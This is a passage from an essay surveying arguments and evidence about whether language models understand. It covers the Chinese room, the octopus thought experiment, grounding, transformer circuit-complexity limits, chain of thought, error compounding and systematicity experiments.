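*The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) applies the same idea to databases with more recent models. The researchers replaced real facts in the tables with false ones and asked questions that a model should answer from the table. GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy did not fall when it only had to look up a single value. It fell by 10 percentage points when the model had to do more with the table, and by 19 points, from 77% to 58%, on the hardest questions. So the model can set aside what it learned in training, but does so less reliably as the reasoning gets longer. This is probably the best evidence here that the weakness Wu's team found persists in 2026 in a milder form.

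A more drastic test is to remove a task's instructions or replace them with misleading ones. In December 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding tried this on Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on millions of choices people made in psychology experiments, to predict human behaviour. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices well, which Liu and Ding took as a sign that it wasn't relying on an understanding of the task.

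Removing the instructions is the weaker version of this test, because a person's earlier choices help predict the next one even if you don't know the rules. Replacing the instructions with one to always press the same key is a stronger test, because people given that instruction would mostly follow it. But a defender of Centaur could say that the recorded choices show people ignoring the false instruction, so it's reasonable to predict that they will keep ignoring it.

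### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues. They used puzzles that get harder as pieces are added, such as disks to move or blocks to stack, and compared models that write out a long chain of thought with similar models that don't. On easy puzzles, the models without a chain of thought did as well or better. On medium ones, the chain of thought helped. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this to mean that both have the same fundamental limitation, and that the chain of thought only delays the failure.

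*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month and acknowledges that Claude Opus did most of the writing. It objects that some of the puzzles were impossible, so no answer could have counted as correct. It also argues that the scoring did not distinguish a model's inability to solve a puzzle from a limit on how much it can write.

The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, shows how that confusion could arise. You move one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes

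2ᴺ − 1 moves,

which is 127 moves for 7 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 4,095 for 12. The method is the same however many disks there are, so the answer gets much longer without needing any new idea. Now imagine a solver that knows the method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time. It would write out a perfect solution 88% of the time with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and under 2% with 12. On a graph this would look like a collapse, but nothing about the solver's grasp of the puzzle would have changed.

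That solver is imaginary, so it doesn't show that the real models failed in this way. The objection about impossible puzzles also applies only to the results for those puzzles, and the objection about the output cap applies only when a solution comes close to the cap. Neither would explain why a model failed a solvable puzzle with a short answer.

You could find out which kind of failure it is by asking for the next move from an unfamiliar position, or for a program that generates the moves. The *Comment* recommends accepting several forms of answer for this reason. A model that could write the program but not the 1,023 moves would have trouble carrying out a long procedure. One that could do neither, even on small puzzles, would be much stronger evidence of a missing ability. The collapse to zero in the original experiment doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

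### Would people pass?

Wu's and Mancoridis's teams both appeal to what people could do, but neither tested a group of people on its tasks and reported the results. The team behind the ARC benchmarks does test people on its visual puzzles.

A fair comparison between models and people also needs similar working conditions. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 got 97.8% of multiplications right with maximum reasoning and 14.2% with minimal reasoning. Comparing the second figure with the scores of people who had pencil and paper would wrongly suggest that GPT-5 can't multiply. Testing people with no paper and a five-second limit would likewise underestimate their ability.

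If competent people fail a task about as often as a model does, the failures are no special reason to deny that the model understands. If people pass easily and the model keeps failing even with a different format, more time and a few examples, that is good evidence that it lacks something the task requires. But a mistake that no person would make doesn't prove that a system understands nothing, since Block's Martians might make strange mistakes too. Such a mistake does mean we can't assume the model has the other abilities of a person with the same exam score, so we have to test for them.

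## Arguments that no program or text-trained system could understand

Some people think no test result could show that certain kinds of system understand. The philosopher Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that nothing understands merely by running a computer program. Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. If either argument is correct, there is a categorical boundary between the systems it covers and those that understand, and making the systems bigger or improving their answers won't get them across it.

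### The Chinese room

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one such story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although that isn't in the story, because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories.

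Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with a lot of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. He uses the rules to choose which characters to hand out in response to the ones that come in. He doesn't know that the incoming characters are stories and questions, or that he is handing out answers. He gets so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he knows what those stories are about. The Chinese stories mean nothing to him, even though he does everything a computer would do if it ran the rulebook as a program.

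The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* sets out the formal version that he gave in 1990, which goes roughly like this:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of operations on symbols, which the machine identifies by shape alone.
2. Minds have contents. A thought about a hamburger is *about* something.
3. Form is not the same thing as content, and is not enough to produce it.
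4. So running a program is never enough for having a mind.

The room is there to support the third premise, and the man in it could be following any program you like.

Searle agrees that understanding comes in degrees. He understands English stories well, French ones less well, German ones less still and Chinese ones not at all. But he says the computer's understanding is "zero", not partial like his understanding of German. He therefore accepts a gradient among things that understand but draws a sharp boundary between them and mere programs, so pointing out that understanding comes in degrees doesn't answer his argument.

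### Three replies to the room

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and the whole system understands Chinese. The third premise would then lose its support, because we couldn't infer from the man's ignorance that the system doesn't understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The man would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese, so no part of him would understand it either.

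That last step doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A committee doesn't speak Welsh just because one member does. Searle adds that the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle comes after which. This assumes what his opponents deny. He accuses them of begging the question too, since their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives the right answers. His charge is partly fair, because the systems reply doesn't establish that the system understands. It shows only that we can't conclude that the system lacks understanding from the fact that the man does.

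The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. People who give this reply can accept all three premises, because they think understanding comes from the program together with its causal connections to the world. Searle points out that they have conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. He is again relying on what the person inside knows, but if causal connections help to give symbols their meaning, it isn't obvious that anyone inside the robot has to know about them.

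The brain-simulator reply challenges the third premise. It imagines a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story. Its proponents ask what she has that the program lacks, if this isn't enough for understanding. Searle responds by replacing the neurons with water pipes and having the man turn the valves until Chinese answers come out. He thinks it absurd that the man and the pipes could together understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause thoughts, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

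A simulated calculator, though, gives sums as good as a real one's. Searle would say that neither calculator knows that "4" means 4. The two sides disagree about whether simulating understanding produces the real thing, as with addition, or doesn't, as with rain, and the water-pipe example doesn't settle the question.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected in 1990 that one man with a rulebook is nothing like a brain, where many simple units work in parallel. We wouldn't expect any single unit to understand the conversation. Searle responded with a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese, each following a few instructions, and said that neither the individuals nor the group would understand a word. The gymnasium resembles a neural network more than the room does, but it is probably a less persuasive example, because it's easier to suppose that a group can do something that none of its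 members can.

Kim, in *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, makes a related point about today's systems. The room is convincing partly because it suggests the AI of 1980, with rules that somebody wrote in advance and symbols that have no relation to one another beyond what the rules state. A language model gets its weights from training, and it encodes related words in similar ways. Kim doesn't claim that this refutes the argument, and it doesn't, because in principle a man could do the model's arithmetic by hand. For each token, Llama-3.1-405B needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so at one operation a second he would need about

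2 × 405 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 26,000 years

to produce a single token. Like Block, Searle needs his example only to be logically possible. But we should be less confident about what such a process would or wouldn't understand than about a man leafing through a rulebook.

### Searle's substrate criterion

Searle accepts that machines can think. He says people are machines of the right kind because the physical and chemical structure of their brains can cause understanding. In his view, anything else that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Martians might have them even if their brains were made of different stuff, but stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes are "the wrong kind of stuff", whatever program they run.

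The Chinese room argument sets a criterion about substrate, not network design. People sometimes cite it to show that transformers can't understand, but if it works, it works equally well against every other design that we could run as a program.

A program's behaviour can't count against Searle's argument, because he assumes from the start that its answers are perfect. He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, and we knew nothing more about it, we would be unable to resist thinking that it had a mind. But he says we would drop the idea once we learned that it was running a formal program.

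Searle calls it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could produce understanding, and compares it to asking whether photosynthesis can happen without chlorophyll. But a chemist can check for photosynthesis by looking for sugar, and Searle doesn't name anything comparable to look for with understanding. He says we attribute minds to dogs because their behaviour makes sense that way and they are made of similar stuff to us. This is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us how to judge a Martian made of something else. So his criterion is hard to apply to systems unlike us, which are the ones we would need it for.

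### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus does well at small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A accepts this because B used to say that sort of thing. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" or "bear" with anything.

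In Bender and Koller's notation, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out *i* from *e*. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A system trained only to predict text sees the expressions and nothing on the other side of the relation.
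3. No amount of data about one side is enough to learn what is on the other.
4. So a system trained only on text can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller cite Searle's Chinese room, but their argument is quite different. Searle grants that the man's answers are perfect, while they expect a system trained only on text to fail a sensitive enough test. The octopus in their thought experiment is a living animal with a brain, so nothing is wrong with its substrate. It lacks a certain kind of data, which somebody could supply.

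The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Bender and Koller support it with another example, a model trained on all the Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The training data contains only the code, not what any program does when it runs, so they think it would be ridiculous to ask the model to work out a program's output. But they concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which specify what output a program should give for a certain input. They say a model could learn something about what Java means from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

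This concession matters more than they suggest. Ordinary text also contains plenty of evidence about what words are for, such as recipes, repair manuals and accounts of what happened when someone followed them. Whether a model can learn to use that evidence without special equipment is an empirical question. The octopus is also at an unfair disadvantage because it has listened to only two people. Someone who had never seen a bear but had read many books about bears might give A quite good advice.

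Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller make claims that an experiment could contradict. They had GPT-2, an early language model, complete the prompt "Three plus five equals" five times. It never produced eight, and they argued that the problem was beyond *any* pure language model. The two-digit sums that GPT-4 later got right count against that claim but don't quite refute it, because GPT-4 also had post-training and so wasn't a pure language model.

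Bender and Koller are less clear about what would change their minds. Some models learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without matched translations. Bender and Koller say that if these models became as accurate as those trained on matched pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest it might only mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Any success could be explained away like that, so to keep the argument testable, they would have to say in advance which tasks require meaning.

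Researchers have been divided about this conclusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning without direct contact

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes largely from its connections with other concepts. If a country made its postage stamps from glass, or sold ones that exist only online, you would still recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill think this is because you know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. We can also understand "aphid-sized accordion", although presumably none exists.

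The accordion is a weak objection to Bender and Koller, who allow that communication can be about abstract or imaginary things. The more serious challenge is to their third premise. Piantadosi and Hill point out that astronomers can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Human concepts produced the text, so a model might similarly recover some of the relations between concepts from it. They cite work in which a model trained on text reproduced key relations among colours, and other work in which models needed only a few examples to connect such relations to the real world.

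Kim describes similar evidence from comparisons of vision models with language models. As the models improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar. A 2026 check found that some of the apparent agreement came from the size of the networks, but concepts that were close together in one model still tended to be close together in another.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that you can't tell what a system means from its architecture or training data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another. They also see no hard transition between meaningless and meaningful. For example, "water" meant something before anyone knew about H₂O, and chemistry enriched its meaning. They think reference matters, but only as one optional part of a concept's role.

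But relations between concepts may not determine what a word refers to. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the stuff in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from "water", yet their words referred to different substances. The usual explanation is that the two words have different histories.

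Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this idea to language models. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats it, he still says something false *about Peano*, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything. A language model, like Luke, has never met Peano, but it learned the name from text whose use of it also goes back to him, so its words may refer to him too.

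So a lack of contact with the world doesn't by itself prevent a model's words from referring to things. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to our linguistic community in the way Luke does. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) pursues this question, noting that Saul Kripke, one of the philosophers behind this theory of reference, thought a speaker has to intend to use a name as others use it. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without thinking about their linguistic community, so any such intention must be very simple. It is unclear whether a model can have even a simple intention of this kind.

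Even if the model's words refer, referring to something takes much less than understanding it. Luke refers to Peano while knowing practically nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that they are asking whether words are connected to the world, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can *learn* that connection.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a model's internal states could have meaning of their own, beyond what we read into them. They argue that some models have the causal and historical relations to the world that such meaning requires, especially models shaped by human feedback. On one common theory of this kind, a state in a frog's brain can be about flies because evolution preserved it for its role in catching them. Training also selects internal states, so if people reward a chatbot for true answers, the states that help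 it get facts right might acquire the function of tracking those facts.

But people also reward answers that merely sound true, so the states might instead acquire the function of tracking what people like to hear. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what the point of grounding is if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding would remove an objection to the claim that models understand, even if understanding also required much more.

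### What images, tools and action change

Searle's argument and the octopus argument give different verdicts on most of the ways to improve a text-trained model.

| Change to the system | Chinese room | Octopus argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More text or a larger network | No difference | No difference |
| Photographs paired with descriptions | No difference | Could teach some meaning |
| Running code and seeing the output | No difference | Could teach what code means |
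| Acting and seeing the results | No difference | Could teach some meaning |
| Material with the brain's causal powers | Could make understanding possible | No difference by itself |

Bender and Koller think images help only if something connects them with the words, so a model trained on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photographs still couldn't answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They also emphasise interaction with other people, citing a report that Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for grounding. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on images as well as text matched people's judgments better, but still lacked, among other things, the ability to simulate how their own actions would affect their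 surroundings.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, so their argument doesn't directly apply to a chatbot that has also learned from captioned images or from running programs. They could still say that such a chatbot has had too little of the right data. But they agree that the more information a learner has besides text, the more aspects of meaning it could learn. They draw a boundary at text alone, but they too describe a gradient beyond it.

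## What a network's design rules out

Searle, like Bender and Koller, supports his boundary with a thought experiment, but the limits of some network designs can be proved. The simplest proof is about the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. In its most basic form, a perceptron is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is greater than a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. This unit can't compute exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

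To get XOR right, the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > *t*.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ *t*.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2*t*. Since *t* isn't negative, 2*t* is at least *t*, so w₁ + w₂ > *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so more data or longer training can't help.

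A network with one hidden layer can compute XOR. One hidden unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5. The output unit subtracts the second from the first and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds 0.5. If only one input is 1, only the first hidden unit switches on, but if both inputs are 1, both hidden units switch on and cancel out.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made limits of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. This is about as good a case as an architectural criterion could have, because the design alone determines the network's expressivity, meaning the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights. But the proof has two caveats that also matter for transformers. It covers one design, and a small change to that design removed the limit. It also doesn't show whether training will find the right weights in the larger network.

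### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed number of rounds of computation before it produces a token, however long the input is. Each round processes all the tokens at once. Computer scientists study this sort of computation with circuits, which pass bits through simple gates such as AND and OR. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

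*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what this comparison has shown. The most important class of problems is TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates can solve it for inputs of every length without exceeding some fixed depth. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half its inputs are 1. Each gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates may grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length *n*, such as n² or n³.

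If a transformer reading *n* tokens has numerical precision that grows no faster than log *n* bits, everything it can compute in one pass is in TC⁰. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit that computes the same function. The circuit needs MAJORITY gates because attention averages over the *n* tokens. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed. Many problems are still in TC⁰, including multiplying two numbers and checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s.

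Keeping track of a changing state is harder. One example is working out the final order of five cups in a row after a long list of swaps, such as "first and third, then second and fifth". There are 120 possible orders, so you never need to remember much, but each swap acts on the result of all the earlier ones.

You could combine the swaps in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. A thousand swaps would take ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a million would take 20. If the number of rounds is fixed, this method fails once the list of swaps is long enough.

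Unlike the perceptron's limit, this one depends on an unproven assumption, because a cleverer method might need fewer rounds. David Barrington showed in 1989 that the five-cup problem is as hard as any in NC¹, a class whose circuits can get deeper with the logarithm of the input length. If constant-depth TC⁰ circuits could solve it for lists of any length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most complexity theorists think they differ, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody even knows whether TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time.

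*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that a somewhat idealised transformer can track any finite system whose algebra is "soluble", which roughly means that it breaks down into overwriting values and counting around a cycle. The rearrangements of four cups are soluble in this sense, but those of five aren't. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a one-pass transformer of this kind can track four cups through any number of rearrangements, but not five. This boundary is sharp, but its location is surprising, and it would be odd to say that a system understands shell games with four cups and has no understanding of them with five.

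### Length, depth and precision

The TC⁰ result is about inputs of unlimited length, and nobody gives a model one of those. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, asked how far a fixed number of layers can go. They proved that for any task that requires tracking a fixed, finite set of states, there is a transformer with *d* layers that gets it right on inputs of up to

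2^((d − 9)/4) + 1

tokens. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for about 54 tokens and 80 layers for about 220,000. These are guarantees rather than ceilings, since some other arrangement of weights might go further.

They also trained transformers on a version of the five-cup problem with up to 1,024 steps, and measured how many steps each could handle with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers, which is close to the four in the formula. Widening the layers helped much less, with each doubling adding only about seven steps. So over the lengths people actually use, adding a few layers at a time lets transformers handle progressively longer problems.

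The same paper has a similar result for deciding whether a network of points contains a route from one point to another. By its formula, 32 layers are enough for a network of 64 points, and 80 layers are enough for about a billion. I would not put much weight on the second figure, because the construction adds n³ blank tokens to the input for a network of n points, or 262,144 tokens for 64 points and a billion for 1,000.

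A transformer's limits also depend on its numerical precision. Real models store each number with a fixed number of bits, often 16. If the precision stays fixed while the input grows without limit, a transformer eventually can't average evenly over all its tokens, and everything it can compute in one pass falls into the smaller class AC⁰, whose circuits have no MAJORITY gates. According to *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024), the TC⁰ limit still holds even at precision far higher than is practical.

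Some papers report that transformers can compute anything, and others that they can't tell an odd number of 1s from an even number, because the papers make different assumptions. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) surveys these assumptions to reconcile findings that seem to contradict each other. The negative result applies to a simplified transformer whose attention heads each attend to a single token and which answers immediately. The positive result applies to a transformer that can write any number of intermediate steps before it answers.

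### Writing down the steps

A model that uses a chain of thought can write down the order of the cups after every swap. Each new line then depends only on the previous line and the next swap, so the model can easily compute it in one pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps for different numbers of steps. The table combines their results with later ones from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

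| Intermediate steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can compute |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task of tracking a finite set of states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

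These results assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the total length, including the steps. The positive results for linear and polynomial numbers of steps also assume idealised attention, which is split evenly among the highest-scoring tokens, and a slight change to how each layer rescales its input.

For 1,000 swaps, ten intermediate steps would be no real help, but a thousand would be enough. A reasoning model's limit therefore depends largely on how much its developers let it write. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of steps is probably too expensive to run on a large model, so the fourth row probably doesn't describe any model on sale.

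Some evidence suggests that reasoning steps help most where the theory predicts they will. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that in three models, a chain of thought helped with mathematics but made almost no difference on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science. The multiple-choice tests also depend more on recall, though, so the difference may not come from the number of steps a problem needs.

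### What a design can do and what training finds

Parity extends XOR to longer strings, giving 1 if the number of 1s is odd. A transformer can compute it with the right weights, but Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, could not train small transformers to do so, even on eight-bit strings. Only 256 such strings exist, and the training set had 65,536 examples, but the five networks got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those training examples right, little better than chance.

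Parity was one of 19 tasks used to compare seven theories of what transformers can do. None explained all the results. TC⁰ correctly predicted whether small transformers would learn a task in only ten cases, mostly because it rules out so little. The best theory got 16 right, but it treats attention as a way of counting and so wrongly predicts that transformers can't find the last time a token appeared and copy what came next, which they learned quite easily.

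The theories were much more reliable when they predicted that a task would be hard than when they predicted it would be easy. Even a correct prediction of failure can be right for the wrong reason. According to several theories, transformers can't express parity, but a network that doesn't fit its own training examples probably has a problem with learning. Changing the training can sometimes fix this. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers failed to learn whether a graph contained a given edge until they got feedback on every edge instead of just the final answer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) similarly concludes that transformers can learn to find routes through a graph, but only from the right data.

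Altabaa and colleagues also gave many of the same tasks to five large language models with reasoning switched off. At 128 items, the models could reliably do only two of them, checking whether a string was all 1s and checking whether a graph contained a given edge. They couldn't reliably tell whether a string had more 1s than 0s. Small transformers trained on that task learned it, even for strings longer than those in their training, so transformer design can't explain why the large models failed at it. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to 128 items.

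*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* makes a more recent comparison, using a new state-tracking benchmark with four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a variable keeps its initial value. At the second, new values can overwrite old ones. At the third, a variable's new value depends on its old one (x = x + 5), and at the fourth, variables swap values. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6 did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder levels, their performance fell to chance when the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

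According to the same paper's theorem, its idealised transformer can reach the third level but not the fourth, so these models failed at something the theorem allows. They are also reasoning models, and the one-pass limit doesn't apply to a model that writes down the state after each update. If these models don't write it down, we would want to know why.

The paper also compares designs more directly, using small models trained on lists of 8 to 256 updates. Recurrent models, which update an internal memory as they read each token, fully learned the swaps, but transformers didn't, even at those lengths. This is good evidence that design affects what a network learns. But the paper also tests Olmo-3-Hybrid, a seven-billion-parameter language model that mixes attention with recurrent layers of a type that can express all four levels. After ordinary training on text, it scored at chance on the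 swaps at every length, so having a design that can do the task wasn't enough.

### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, has argued that producing text one token at a time has a built-in flaw. Suppose each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off track, that these mistakes are independent, and that the model can never get back. The chance that it is still on track after *n* tokens is

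(1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01 and n = 1,000, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000.

Errors sometimes compound in roughly this way. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites a 2021 result in which the success rate of Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain.

But people also write one word after another, and we sometimes cross things out. Suppose that at each step a model that has gone off track has a probability *r* of getting back. Let *p* be the share of time it spends on track in the long run. Over a long run, it must leave the track as often as it returns, so

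p × e = (1 − p) × r,

which gives

p = r/(e + r).

If e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the model is on track about 91% of the time, however long the answer gets. If r is only 0.01, it is on track half the time. LeCun's conclusion that the answer will almost certainly end up wrong follows only if r is 0.

The right formula depends on the task. If a solution to the Tower of Hanoi counts only when every move is correct, one bad move ruins it, so *r* is effectively 0. If only the final answer to a calculation matters, the model can notice a mistake on line 12 and correct it on line 20. The size of *r* also depends on training. A base model might follow a mistake with more mistakes, while post-training could reward a model for spotting them.

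Whether or not LeCun's forecast about language models proves right, this argument doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of a correct answer, even if a model can't recover from its errors. If each step has a probability e of error, the model has an even chance of finishing about 0.69/e steps without one. Greater reliability therefore makes longer answers possible, from about 69 steps if e = 0.01 to about 690 if e = 0.001.

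### Systematicity

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published the best-known argument about what neural networks lack. It goes roughly like this:

1. Human thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".
2. This isn't a coincidence, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. A classical architecture explains it. Such a system builds both thoughts from the same symbols, for Jerry, Paul and loving, and its rules operate on how the symbols are put together.
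4. A neural network without this kind of structure might handle both sentences or only one, depending on its connections, so its design doesn't explain why the two abilities go together.
5. So a neural network either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it only by implementing a classical architecture.

The conclusion is about explaining human minds. It doesn't rule out neural networks that behave systematically, although people often cite it as if it did. The fourth premise also seems to apply to classical systems. A programmer could write a symbolic program with a rule for "Jerry loves Paul" and none for "Paul loves Jerry", so using symbols doesn't guarantee systematicity unless the rules are general enough.

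In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran an experiment on the dispute using SCAN, a set of about 20,000 commands, such as "jump twice", each paired with the actions it calls for. When they trained recurrent networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best got 99.8% of the rest right. They then trained networks on commands that combined other verbs in many ways but included "jump" only on its own. A person who knows what "walk twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice", but the best network got only about 1% of the new "jump" commands right. When they trained networks on short commands and tested them on ones that called for longer sequences of actions, the best got about 21% right.

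Another of their results makes it less clear that this was a serious failure of design. When they held back combinations of "turn left" in the same way, the best network got about 90% right. The training commands still included left turns in many other phrases, such as "walk left". The networks had the same kind of design in both cases but differed in their training commands.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar split in later work with transformers. In tests on artificial data, standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure, but they fail almost completely when the structure is new, for example when phrases nest more deeply than in training. Some of this failure was due to the tests. The models had learned quirks in the way the correct answers were written, and they improved significantly when researchers removed the quirks without changing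 the meaning.

In 2023, Lake and Baroni changed the training instead. They gave a standard transformer many small invented languages, each with rules it had to work out from a few examples. They compared it with 25 people on instructions in a new language, in which some made-up words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating. People got about 81% right and the transformer about 82%. The transformer also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people.

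Critics found that the network failed on trivial variations of what it had learned and on instructions that called for more repetitions than any in its training. I think both sides have a point. The experiment shows that a transformer's design doesn't rule out this kind of generalisation, because a network of the same design managed it after different training. But Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity, and this network's ability depends on the right series of training exercises and fails outside the range they covered. People's score of 81% suggests that they aren't perfectly systematic either, so it is less clear than it was in 1988 that a theory of the mind should guarantee systematicity.

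Recent debate concerns how models represent sentences. According to the news site Infobae, James Fodor (not Jerry Fodor), Carsten Murawski and Shinsuke Suzuki scanned the brains of 30 people reading 108 sentences for a study in *eLife*. Some sentences used nearly the same words but reversed the roles, such as who bites and who gets bitten. The researchers compared the brain activity with the internal states of eight transformer language models.

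All eight models matched the brain data better than a simple model that ignored word order, but clearly worse than one that explicitly represented who did what to whom. They also treated sentences with reversed roles as more alike than people did. The researchers take this as evidence against the claim that transformers represent sentence meaning much as the brain does.

That seems reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the models can't tell who bit whom. The researchers accept that models can identify grammatical structure when asked to. Two sentences can also have similar overall representations and still differ in the one respect that determines who was bitten. All eight models were transformers trained on text, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the design or the training caused the difference.

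### From a design to an incapacity

One argument holds that language models can't understand stories because following a story requires tracking who has what, and transformers can't track states. This argument draws on a theorem, but its conclusion follows only if three other things are also true.

To rule out a capability, a theorem has to cover the system people use. The TC⁰ limit applies to each token a chatbot writes, but not to what it works out over a thousand tokens. It also doesn't cover a model that can write and run programs.

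The task also has to require the computation that the theorem excludes. The limit is on perfect answers for inputs of any length, whereas most stories are short and involve simple changes. If Anna gives Ben the key, for example, the new owner replaces the old one, which is the benchmark's second level. Code is a better example for the sceptic, because the same researchers found that in many of the short Python programs they examined, the output depended on the variables at a large share of the steps, as it does at the two harder levels.

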